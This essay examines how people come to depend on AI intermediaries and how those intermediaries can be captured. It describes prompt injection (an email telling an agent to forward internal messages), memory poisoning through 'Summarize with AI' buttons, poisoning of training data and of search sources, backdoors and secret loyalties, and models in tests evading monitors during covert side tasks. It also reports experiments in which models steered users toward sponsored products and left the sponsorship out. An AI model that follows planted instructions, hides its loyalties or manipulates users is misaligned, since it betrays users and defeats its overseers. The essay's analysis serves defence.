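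Dependence also exposes users to changes they did not choose. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the account of a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion over more than a year. An update by the operator made the companion colder, and the user grieved and left. Operators regularly change their services, so users can suffer this kind of loss without an outage or an attack.

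Social pressure makes it harder to keep using old methods. One of the Korean participants had once considered using a chatbot cheating, but now thought that only people who didn't use one were losing out. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, a participant who writes code described pressure to move faster and saw little benefit in spending hours on a problem unaided. People who keep practising in case of a rare failure are at a disadvantage every day.

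Institutions face the same choice on a larger scale. A bank's fraud helpline might have enough staff for 1,000 calls a day. If an AI system starts handling 95% of the calls, and the bank keeps only enough people for the other 50, a system failure would leave the helpline with 20 times as many calls as it can answer. Rehiring takes months, and the experienced staff may have left the profession. Each customer could reasonably have thought of the helpline as a fallback, but it works only if they don't all need it at once. AI services do fail for many users at once, as ChatGPT did during an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025.

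### What a year of failure would cost

An invented example shows how these processes combine. Without an intermediary, a person has 100 risky encounters a year and 2% of them cause harm, so they suffer 2 harms a year. With an intermediary, they have 500 encounters a year and 0.1% cause harm, so they suffer 0.5 harms a year. Meanwhile, their own skill has decayed, so 5% of encounters would cause harm without help. If the intermediary stops working for a year and the person still has 500 encounters, they suffer 500 × 5% = 25 harms.

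Let q be the chance that the intermediary fails in a given year. Reliance reduces expected harm as long as

0.5 × (1 − q) + 25 × q < 2

which gives q < 1.5 / 24.5, or about 6%. The person can afford one year of failure in about 16. The next table separates the effects of skill decay and extra exposure.

| What reliance changes | Harms in a normal year | Harms in a year of failure | Reliance pays while q is below |
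|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill nor exposure | 0.1 | 2 | 100% |
| Skill only | 0.1 | 5 | 39% |
| Exposure only | 0.5 | 10 | 16% |
| Both | 0.5 | 25 | 6% |

If neither a person's exposure nor their skill changes, a failure only returns them to their original level of risk, so even a very unreliable intermediary is worth having. In this example, extra exposure does more damage than lost skill, partly because exposure increases fivefold while the unaided harm rate increases only two and a half times.

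The loss of alternatives determines how long a failure lasts. If the person notices the problem and finds a replacement within a month, the failure adds about 2 harms instead of 24.5, and reliance is worthwhile as long as q is below about 73%. A person who could quickly go back to 100 encounters a year would do even better. Fast detection and a working fallback therefore help far more in this example than a modest improvement in the intermediary's reliability.

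The calculation leaves out the benefits of the extra encounters. If each encounter's benefit is a hundredth the size of a harm, the additional 400 offset 4 harms a year, and the 6% threshold rises to about 22%. However, 25 harms in one year may be much worse than 25 spread over a lifetime, especially if the first few use up the person's savings.

### When the intermediary steers

The example assumes that a failed intermediary only stops helping, but a captured one can do more damage by recommending the dangerous offer, explaining away the user's doubts and hiding the safe alternatives. In the puzzle experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot did worse than people who had no chatbot. If steering raises the harm rate from 5% to 20%, a year of capture brings 100 harms, and reliance reduces expected harm only if the chance of such a year is below about 1.5%.

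A user harmed twice a week would soon notice, so a sensible captor would instead betray the user on one decision that does as much harm as 100 ordinary harms. The threshold is again about 1.5%, but the user has seen only one extra harm and may blame it on bad luck. Discreet capture also lasts longer. If it typically goes unnoticed for ten years, the chance of it starting in any given year has to stay below about 0.15%.

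The probability of capture, q, also isn't fixed when someone is choosing whether to attack. As users bring larger decisions to an intermediary and lose other ways of making them, control over it becomes more valuable, and outsiders will spend more to get it. An owner's incentives also change once users find it hard to leave. Reliance can therefore make capture both more harmful and more likely, and a record from the years when people used the system only to guard against parcel scams would understate both the harm and the probability.

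### Dai's lock-in argument

The losses so far fall on individuals, who might be able to help one another recover. In his debate with Christiano, Wei Dai described how widespread filtering could prevent them from doing so.

Suppose Paul's AI uses the filter Dai had guessed at, which flags anything an uncompromised Dai would be unlikely to say. People change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, so the filter has to predict how Dai's views might develop naturally. If Dai reaches an unexpected conclusion and wants to discuss it, his own AI warns him that the message will make Paul's AI more suspicious and raise his risk of being blocked, now or later, and asks whether he still wants to send it. Dai may well decide not to. If most people face such warnings, moral and philosophical progress comes to depend more on what the filters predict and allow than on what people think.

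The filters would then need a very good model of natural change, which early versions probably wouldn't have. Normally people could notice the problem and fix it together. But someone who proposes loosening the filters to fix it looks much like an attacker, and neither people nor their AIs can tell the two apart. The mistake is locked in because the filters obstruct the conversations that would correct it.

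A filter could strongly affect which ideas spread without blocking many messages. Suppose it passes 99% of messages with familiar ideas and 80% of those with unfamiliar ones, and an idea has to pass through ten people, each with such a filter. A familiar idea gets through all ten about 90% of the time, and an unfamiliar one about 11%. These numbers are invented, and real ideas usually have more than one route.

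People already adjust their language to filters. TikTok users write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they believe the platform suppresses the ordinary word. This supports the first half of Dai's argument, but it also shows people getting around a filter together and in public. A much more capable filter would recognize what the substitute means, so this workaround may not last.

Christiano's answer was to judge a message by its likely effect. This helps in ordinary cases, since Paul's AI would have no reason to block a surprising message that did him no harm. But he conceded that for people working out moral questions together, his approach would closely resemble the one Dai described. An AI that cannot tell whether a new moral argument is sound can judge it by little except how unusual it is and who benefits from it.

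Christiano's larger reply was that protection can keep society's options open. He wanted people to stay safe and keep enough control to do whatever they later decide is right. He thought most people would prefer this to building an AI that reaches the right conclusions about everything, and that it was less likely to lock in wrong answers. Dai objected that such an AI could advise people and leave them in control. He also worried that people might ask their AIs to protect them from "value drift" without being able to tell drift from progress. Christiano accepted that a protected civilisation might fail to develop as it wished, and might have to decide which changes counted as drift.

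Christiano is right that a society overwhelmed by manipulation has few options left, so refusing protection would not preserve them. But protection preserves options only if people can still change the protection. Dai's argument is strongest where nearly everyone uses the same few filters and a proposal must pass other people's filters before they can hear it. It is much weaker if people can read what their filter blocked, or meet in person and agree to change it. The second half of the argument also remains a prediction, since no society has yet depended on filters this capable.

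### Doctors, banks and food inspectors

People have long relied on experts, often with all three effects present. In rich countries, hardly anyone can test milk for bacteria, people eat food from producers they will never meet, and very few could go back to keeping a cow. Yet this reliance has been stable for generations and has made people healthier.

Sharma and colleagues note that doctors control access to prescription drugs and shape what patients believe about their own health, so they could take power away from patients. Whether this happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. The medical profession has responded with ethical training and principles that put the patient's choices and welfare first. Deferring to an expert is therefore not a sign that something has gone wrong.

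Stable reliance can still go badly wrong, as it has in banking. Deposit insurance lets people stop worrying about whether their bank is sound, and it has largely ended bank runs. It also removes a reason for depositors to avoid reckless banks. In the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, insured lenders took large risks under weak supervision, and the rescue cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. Most small depositors kept their money because the insurance came from outside the failed institutions.

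Several features that make reliance on doctors, deposit insurers and food inspectors stable are weaker for AI intermediaries. A bad update can reach hundreds of millions of users in a day, far more people than one bad doctor can harm. A patient can get a second opinion from a doctor who trained elsewhere, and a depositor has an insurer with its own money at stake. Food poisoning usually causes symptoms within days, so inspectors can trace the source and shut it down. A fraud that empties a bank account is similarly visible, so relying on scam filters seems fairly similar to relying on food inspectors. But when an assistant slowly shifts its users' political or moral views, there is no comparable sign of harm, and the people it has persuaded are unlikely to ask anyone to investigate.

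## Capture through the material an intermediary reads and learns from

An outsider can influence an AI intermediary without breaking into the company that runs it, because the text the intermediary reads and learns from can affect its judgment. A stranger's message reaches it in the same form as its own instructions, and it learned to judge messages partly from text that strangers wrote.

| What the outsider changes | Who can do it | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
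|---|---|---|---|
| The message or page the assistant is reading | Anyone who can send a message or get text onto a page | Usually one task, though a payment or a leaked file may be gone for good | Every user whose assistant reads it and falls for it |
| The assistant's memory | Anyone who gets the user to click a prepared link, or the assistant to read a planted instruction | Until someone deletes the entry | One user per successful attempt |
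| The sources it looks up | Anyone who can publish pages that search tools find | As long as the pages keep turning up | Everyone who asks about that subject |
| The data it learned from | Anyone, for text on the public web; mostly company insiders, for later stages of training | The life of the model | Potentially every user of the model |

Outsiders who want more reach usually have to accept less control. The sender of an email chooses the exact words the assistant will read, but someone who posts text online hoping it will enter a training set can't know whether it will get past the developer's filters or have the intended effect. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, calls this a "spray and pray" operation.

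### Instructions hidden in a message

*Prompt injection* is text that an AI finds in material it reads and mistakes for an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user tells an AI agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

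Databases have a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into the name field of a web form, and a badly written site would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. Language models have no such separation. They receive the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text, and have to work out which parts to follow. Developers can mark where the email starts and train the model to give it less authority, but this creates a strong tendency, not an enforced rule. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that, for this reason, the problem may never go away completely. ITPro reports that OpenAI also treats it as a long-term security problem.

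An assistant can't ignore every instruction it finds in a message. Ordinary emails often contain instructions, and a user may well ask the assistant to do what a landlord's email says. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on what the user wanted, which it can't determine from the text alone.

A shopping agent can reduce its exposure to manipulative content by staying on well-known sites, but a scam filter has to read scams written by people who know it will read them.

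Attackers' success rates have fallen quickly, but they vary widely with the agent's task and the number of attempts. The figures below come from Anthropic's own reports on its 2026 models. VentureBeat published the figures for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the rest. Gray Swan is a security firm with a general test of prompt injection.

| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate |
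|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding agent with limited tools, 200 attempts | 0% |
| | Agent that operates a screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| | Same agent, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| | Same agent with added safeguards, by the 200th attempt | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| | Browser agent | 3.7% |
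| | Browser agent with added safeguards | 0% |

If each attempt on the screen-operating agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The actual results must have been much more uneven, with attacks succeeding almost immediately on some tasks and never succeeding on about a fifth. The success rate after many attempts is more relevant for a product anybody can subscribe to, because attackers can rehearse against it.

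The 0% for browsers comes from 129 scenarios. By the rule used earlier for clean records, the true failure rate could still be about 2.3%, and real attackers will try things the testers didn't. More capable models also aren't always more robust. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, let through 0.93% of the browser attacks without added safeguards, a quarter of the rate for Opus 5.

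In September, Anthropic called Fable 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark. It tested the model with the filters users encounter, which can send a request to the older Opus 4.8 instead. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rate.

Anthropic has added a scanner for the browser that looks for hidden instructions before the model reads a page, and a second layer that blocks dangerous actions. OpenAI has trained the model in its Atlas browser on simulated attacks and employs a team to find new ones. In February it also added an "Elevated Risk" label to ChatGPT that warns users before some potentially dangerous actions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show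 Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, having ordinary software check every action against the user's permissions, and requiring a person to approve payments and data exports. These three measures work even when the model has been fooled. Approval is probably the weakest, since people become less careful as an agent's good record grows.

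These defenses protect an intermediary's actions better than its judgments. Software can block a payment because it is a distinct event. When an attacker only wants a scam filter to pass a message, there is no unusual action to block, because the filter reports that the message looks fine, as it does for most messages. CaMeL, a stricter design that Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, has the same gap. The model that plans actions never sees untrusted text, and the model that reads the text can't act. But the reading model can still be fooled about what the text is, and an intermediary that warns people relies entirely on that model's judgment.

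Defenders have one advantage because honest senders have little reason to hide instructions to an AI in a message. Finding such instructions is therefore good evidence against the sender, even if a scanner can't tell whether the offer itself is fraudulent. Some ordinary companies have started hiding such instructions too, though, and the evidence weakens as more of them do.

### What the assistant remembers

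Many assistants keep notes about their user between conversations, such as a preferred writing style or a recurring task. *Memory poisoning* means inserting an unauthorised instruction or false claim into these notes, where the assistant will treat it as the user's own preference.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to promote themselves by planting instructions in AI assistants' memory. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Most of the examples asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source, while the most aggressive ones inserted whole passages of marketing copy.

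The companies usually did this through a button marked "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and instructions on what to remember. All 31 companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. They needed little skill, because free tools generate these buttons, which are advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

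The study found attempts but doesn't establish how many succeeded. A link in an email doesn't show that anyone clicked it, that the assistant saved the instruction, or that a saved instruction changed a later answer. Microsoft found that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it reviewed in total, so the share that the 50 prompts represent is unknown. The report's most alarming case is an invented one, in which a finance chief commits millions to a supplier because of a button clicked weeks earlier. Microsoft also sells some of the tools it recommends for finding these links.

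Still, an assistant that recommends a company because of a planted note has been captured in the sense used here, though only on one subject. A single click can also affect many answers, since someone who asks about investments twice a week would get about 50 answers in six months with the note in place.

Many of the businesses that use these buttons have comment sections or forums on their sites, and Microsoft points out that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust whatever strangers post there. A company that wanted more recommendations would then have also made scammers more likely to be believed.

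Memory is the easiest of the four places to clean. Most assistants let users see their saved notes and delete any they don't recognise, though Microsoft doubts that many users would think to look. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. This may work better here than in other kinds of capture, since the assistant treats the note as the user's own wish and has no reason to conceal it unless the note says otherwise. A provider could also require the user's confirmation before saving anything from a request that arrived through a link. Software can enforce that rule by checking where the request came from, without having to interpret its wording.

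### What the assistant looks up

An outsider can also influence an assistant without tampering with it, by changing the material it reads or learns from. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that they published at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suggested that they were aimed at the software that collects text for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

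NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request a propagandist might make. Of the 450 answers, about 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Seven of the ten chatbots cited articles from the network as sources.

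Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues got much smaller figures in an audit of four chatbots, published in August 2025 in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to sites in the network, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. These references tended to appear on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The team concluded that such gaps, known as *data voids*, explained the references, and found little evidence that Moscow had successfully groomed the chatbots.

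NewsGuard tested claims it already knew the network was pushing, and two of its three prompt types invited the chatbot to go along with them. This makes its audit a reasonable stress test but a poor estimate of what most people see when they ask about the news. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. The other audit's 5% is probably closer to ordinary experience, though it also depends on which questions the researchers chose. Both audits are more than a year old, and chatbots have changed a lot since.

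Data voids explain why the network's articles turn up, but the network can still do harm. Suppose 20 sites in a network carry the same false story, and an assistant picks its sources at random from everything on the subject. The network supplies about 4% of what the assistant reads if there are 500 reliable pages, and 80% if there are only five. Search tools rank pages instead of drawing them at random, but ranking can't help much when there are so few reliable pages.

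Propagandists can also create a void by inventing an event. No reliable outlet will have covered something that didn't happen, at least until a fact-checker notices the story. So the people most exposed are those who ask early, about obscure subjects, or in languages with few news outlets, and they also have the fewest other ways to check.

The data-void account suggests easier remedies than retraining a model. A provider can drop known network sites from its search results, which ends their influence through that route at once. It can also have the assistant tell the user when it has found only weak sources. Neither remedy would remove the same articles from a model's training data, and auditors who see only the answers often can't tell which route a false claim took. A link to the article suggests the claim was retrieved, but a false claim with no cited source could have come from either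 route.

### What the model learned

*Data poisoning* means planting material in the data a model learns from. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and it ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The text let users get around the model's safety rules. He worked alone and had no access to the company that made the model.

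Poisoning a model may take little text. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers and others in which 250 documents were enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models learned from far more text, but the number of documents needed stayed about the same. Random sampling is therefore unlikely to find the poison in a large training set. If the set has 250 million documents and 250 are poisoned, an inspector who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding one.

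However, the backdoor in that experiment was crude, making the model produce gibberish when given a particular phrase. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. They may be right, but the result is weak evidence that poisoning could instill a subtle preference that survives all the later stages of training.

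In those later stages, known as post-training, the developer uses smaller collections of examples and ratings to shape the model's behavior. Most of this material is private, so an attacker usually needs someone inside the company. An insider can study the filters and write data that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet this data less carefully than text from the web. Outsiders have one way in, through user feedback. A group could repeatedly coax slanted answers out of an assistant and rate them highly.

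Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely to attack training data. They leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main threats because stealing a model or holding data to ransom pays better. Consistent with this, the 31 companies Microsoft identified, which wanted money, targeted assistants' memory, where one button costs almost nothing and may pay off within weeks. An ordinary user is therefore more likely to encounter commercial capture in an assistant's memory or sources than in its training, where a successful attack would be rarer but would reach far more people.

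### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A fixed-trigger backdoor ties one signal to one behaviour. For example, a poisoned assistant might call any investment safe if the page describing it contains a certain odd phrase. The attacker has to put that phrase on every page they want the assistant to misjudge, and a defender who happens to find it can reproduce the fault at will.

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. Without any trigger phrase, an assistant secretly loyal to a bank might steer one customer towards an expensive loan, talk another out of a complaint, and behave impeccably with a third who seemed likely to check. The attacker doesn't have to foresee any of these situations. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a spectrum from behaviour triggered by a phrase to general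 secret loyalty. Narrow loyalties, which favour one actor only in certain circumstances, fall in between.

Banerjee and Aarne saw the model's capability as the main difference. The same poisoned data might give a weak model a clumsy bias and a strong one the ability to plan on the attacker's behalf and avoid detection. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and intelligence for this but might soon have them.

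That judgement already looks dated. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, was among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Researchers assigned the covert tasks in these tests, and neither company reported finding a hidden loyalty. So models now have much of the skill they would need to act on a secret loyalty, but the tests don't show whether poisoned data could give them a lasting aim to use it for. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure that text planted on the public web would be precise enough to do this, and they worry more about someone with access to post-training.

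A general political slant is much easier to find than a secret loyalty, because it appears whenever politics comes up. Anthropic's test for slant gives a model 1,350 pairs of opposing requests across 150 topics and checks whether it treats both sides equally. Mythos 5.1 did in 98.3% of cases. A loyalty that is active in one conversation in 100,000 might not change this score. An auditor who ran 10,000 typical conversations would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 1,000 affected ones. Auditors can improve their odds if they guess well about where a loyalty would appear. In 2026 tests on small models, questioning a model from outside was a weak way to detect a secret loyalty.

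### Controlling the data and the model's history

If auditors can't rely on questioning the finished model, more of the protection has to come from how the developer builds it. *AI Integrity* recommends filtering poisoned examples out of training data and recording what went into each model and where it came from. Lamerton and Roger found some support for filtering. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though it became less precise as the share fell. But 3% is about one document in 32, a far higher share than the one in a million in the 250-document example above.

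Filters also depend on poisoned data being recognisable. Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack in which an AI judge failed to remove the harmful examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another, the model inferred both the trigger and the bad behaviour from innocent-looking examples, though neither appeared in the data. Records of where the data came from would not have stopped either attack, but they can help a developer who later finds a fault to trace the likely source, remove it and check which other models learned from it.

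An attacker might also train a corrupted copy of a model and swap it for the real one. To guard against this, Banerjee and Aarne propose *provenance*, a verifiable history of the model. At each stage, the developer computes and signs a short fingerprint of the model's files, and anyone who later runs the model can check that the fingerprint still matches. This check would catch a swapped model but not one that learned from poisoned data, since the poisoned model's files are exactly the ones the developer produced.

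Against insiders, the report recommends strict access controls and logs that nobody can alter. These should work reasonably well against a junior engineer. They are weaker against a chief executive, who can often override a control, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the review that follows. (An owner willing to use its control openly has no need of a secret loyalty.)

AI control, the last of the four approaches in *AI Integrity*, assumes that some tampering will get through and monitors the deployed model to block harmful behaviour. It has the same weakness as the action-blocking defence against prompt injection. It is much easier for a monitor to stop an agent from emptying an account than to detect that an assistant's view of a pension fund is slightly too favourable.

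Banerjee and Aarne think all four approaches are badly underdeveloped and that companies won't pay for enough of the work on their own. They want the US government to organise exercises in which private security firms try to poison leading models. The organisers would know what was planted and where, so they could measure how much of it the developer's defences missed, which is impossible with a real attack that nobody has discovered.

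## Capture by owners, advertisers and governments

The company that runs an AI intermediary can change how it behaves without hiding text in an email or slipping documents into its training data. The company chooses the system's instructions, its sources and what its training rewards, and can usually change them without telling users. Advertisers can pay the company to make these changes, and governments can order it to.

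One of the clearest cases of capture predates chatbots and involved simpler software. Practice Fusion gave American doctors free, advertising-funded software for patient records, which also displayed alerts about treatment. From 2016 to 2019, one alert prompted doctors to consider pain treatments that included opioids. Purdue Pharma, an opioid maker, had paid nearly $1 million for the alert, and its marketing staff had helped design it. The alert appeared about 230 million times, and doctors had no way to tell it from advice that nobody had paid for. In 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle this and other charges.

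### What an owner can change

The mildest method is ranking. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service above its rivals' in search results. A search engine still lists the rivals further down the page, but an assistant that recommends three pension funds may never mention a fourth.

Default choices affect people who express no preference. Evidence in a US antitrust trial showed that Google paid Apple and other companies $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. An assistant that books through one travel site unless told otherwise gives that site the same advantage.

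Hidden instructions take less work. Most assistants run with a *system prompt*, text that the operator places before the conversation and the user normally doesn't see. The operator can add one sentence that changes everyone's answers within minutes, and remove it just as quickly.

Training targets take longer to change and leave less evidence. If a company rewards a model for answers that lead to purchases, the model may learn to favour whatever sells, even though nobody instructed it to. This is misalignment at first, but it becomes capture once the company notices the bias and keeps it because it is profitable.

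An AI assistant's owner can be someone other than its developer. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, imagines a nurse who tells her employer's assistant about her exhaustion and debts, then asks it whether to accept extra shifts at reduced pay. The hospital controls the assistant and is short of staff, so it has an interest in her answer even if the developer has none.

### Advertising in chatbots

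In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort". He also said that he hated ads and that they put the company's incentives at odds with the user's, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to adults in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and low-cost Go plan. By October the programme had reached 89 countries, and Search Engine Journal's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

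OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads are labeled and separate from the answer, and that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply and another picks the ad, using a language model that reads the conversation. People on the more expensive plans see no ads, and free users can opt out of them if they accept fewer messages a day.

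The rules on where ads may appear have changed faster. At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports four changes between March and August. OpenAI's help pages now say that ads are kept away from "personal health" and that some health and financial companies may advertise. AdExchanger's *Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT* explains that an ad for an American hospital approved by OpenAI might appear beside a general question about heart health, but not in a conversation that strongly implies the user is ill. In September, OpenAI told some partners that it would stop taking ads for image and audio tools that compete with its own. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cuts Off Rivals' Ads on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI's published policy did not mention this.

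None of these changes breaks the promise about answers, and OpenAI said from the start that it would expand. But the rules changed substantially between February and November 20, the date of the latest version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026). In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI also said that it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT.

In May, Google announced tests of ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. A paid entry can appear inside a list of recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip. According to Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), these entries are labeled "Sponsored" and come with an "independent AI explainer" written by Gemini. It's hard to see how the explainer is independent, since Gemini is Google's own model and the advertiser pays Google. Microsoft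 has shown ads in its Copilot assistant since 2024. Google says it has no plans for ads in the separate Gemini app, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot*.

No public evidence shows that a payment has changed an answer from ChatGPT. Outsiders can't inspect the separation between answers and ads, but they could test part of it by asking the same questions from free accounts that accept ads and free accounts that decline them. OpenAI would have trouble explaining a consistent difference. Identical answers would be less informative, because both kinds of account may use the same model and so share any slant from training. Such a slant could arise if a company chose between new versions of its assistant partly by revenue. It would then favour a version that tends to suggest products over one that tends to tell people they don't need to buy anything, even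 if no advertiser had influenced any answer directly. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, but outsiders can't verify this.

A company may also lose trust by labeling its ads honestly. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of advertising on AI platforms, cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an ad for a product the user had asked about made the AI seem less neutral and reduced people's trust in it. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its own measures of trust. If Qin's result holds more widely, a company that hides sponsorship could look more trustworthy than one that discloses it.

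### Advisers with hidden incentives

Experiments can show what would happen if an assistant promoted whatever its owner was paid to promote. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people rated four options in each of several invented situations, talked to an AI agent, and rated the options again. One option was good for the person and three were harmful. Some people talked to a neutral agent, some to an agent with a hidden aim, and others to an agent with both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

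In the financial situations, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% when it also had the tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral agent. (The paper's abstract instead gives 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one.) In the emotional situations, such as a conflict with a friend, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The tactics did not raise the rate of harmful switches, presumably because a modern language model can persuade people without being told how. An owner who wants to turn an assistant against its users therefore has to give it a goal but needs very little expertise.

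Manipulation can't be assumed to explain every bad choice, since the figure for the neutral agent was 28.3%. The decisions were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by following bad advice. Still, 87% of those who used the manipulative agent for financial matters found it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. More may have been suspicious, since the researchers didn't ask about motives directly.

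In a larger experiment with real products, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to pick an e-book to keep. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table gives the average score.

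| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and an advance warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

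Labels hardly helped when the chatbot itself promoted products, since the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Good placement in a neutral chat had little effect even without a label. These results suggest that OpenAI's policy of separating ads from answers matters much more than its labels. They also suggest that an ad with an AI-written argument for the product, as in Google's tests, deserves more suspicion than a plain card below the reply.

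The covert chatbot raised sponsored choices about 21 points above chance, half as much as the chatbot that persuaded without hiding it, and the detection score also fell by about half. An owner who wants to avoid discovery may have to accept smaller gains from each user, like the attacker in the earlier example who sends milder drafts.

The experiment probably understates the possible harm, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. People who had used the persuasive chatbots kept their book instead of a $1 bonus about as often as everyone else. When the researchers told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. Someone who captured a chatbot to sell overpriced pensions would do more damage, although buyers might also resist more.

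*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would go along with such a scheme. Each of 23 models acted as a travel assistant, with a system prompt that encouraged it to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. Given a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%), so an auditor who always posed as a poor user would underestimate the problem.

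In a second test, the user asked for a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. When a model brought up the sponsored alternative, it failed to make the sponsorship clear 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about either flight in the models' replies, so fact-checking them would not have revealed the omission. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so we can't infer from these rates how ChatGPT handles its advertisers' products.

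Users do have an easy defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten models and from 53% to zero in OpenAI's two. The table puts the prices side by side, and the models did not falsify comparisons, though they did hide them. The defence should therefore work less well when the assistant chooses which options to put in the table, or when the user does not know what to compare.

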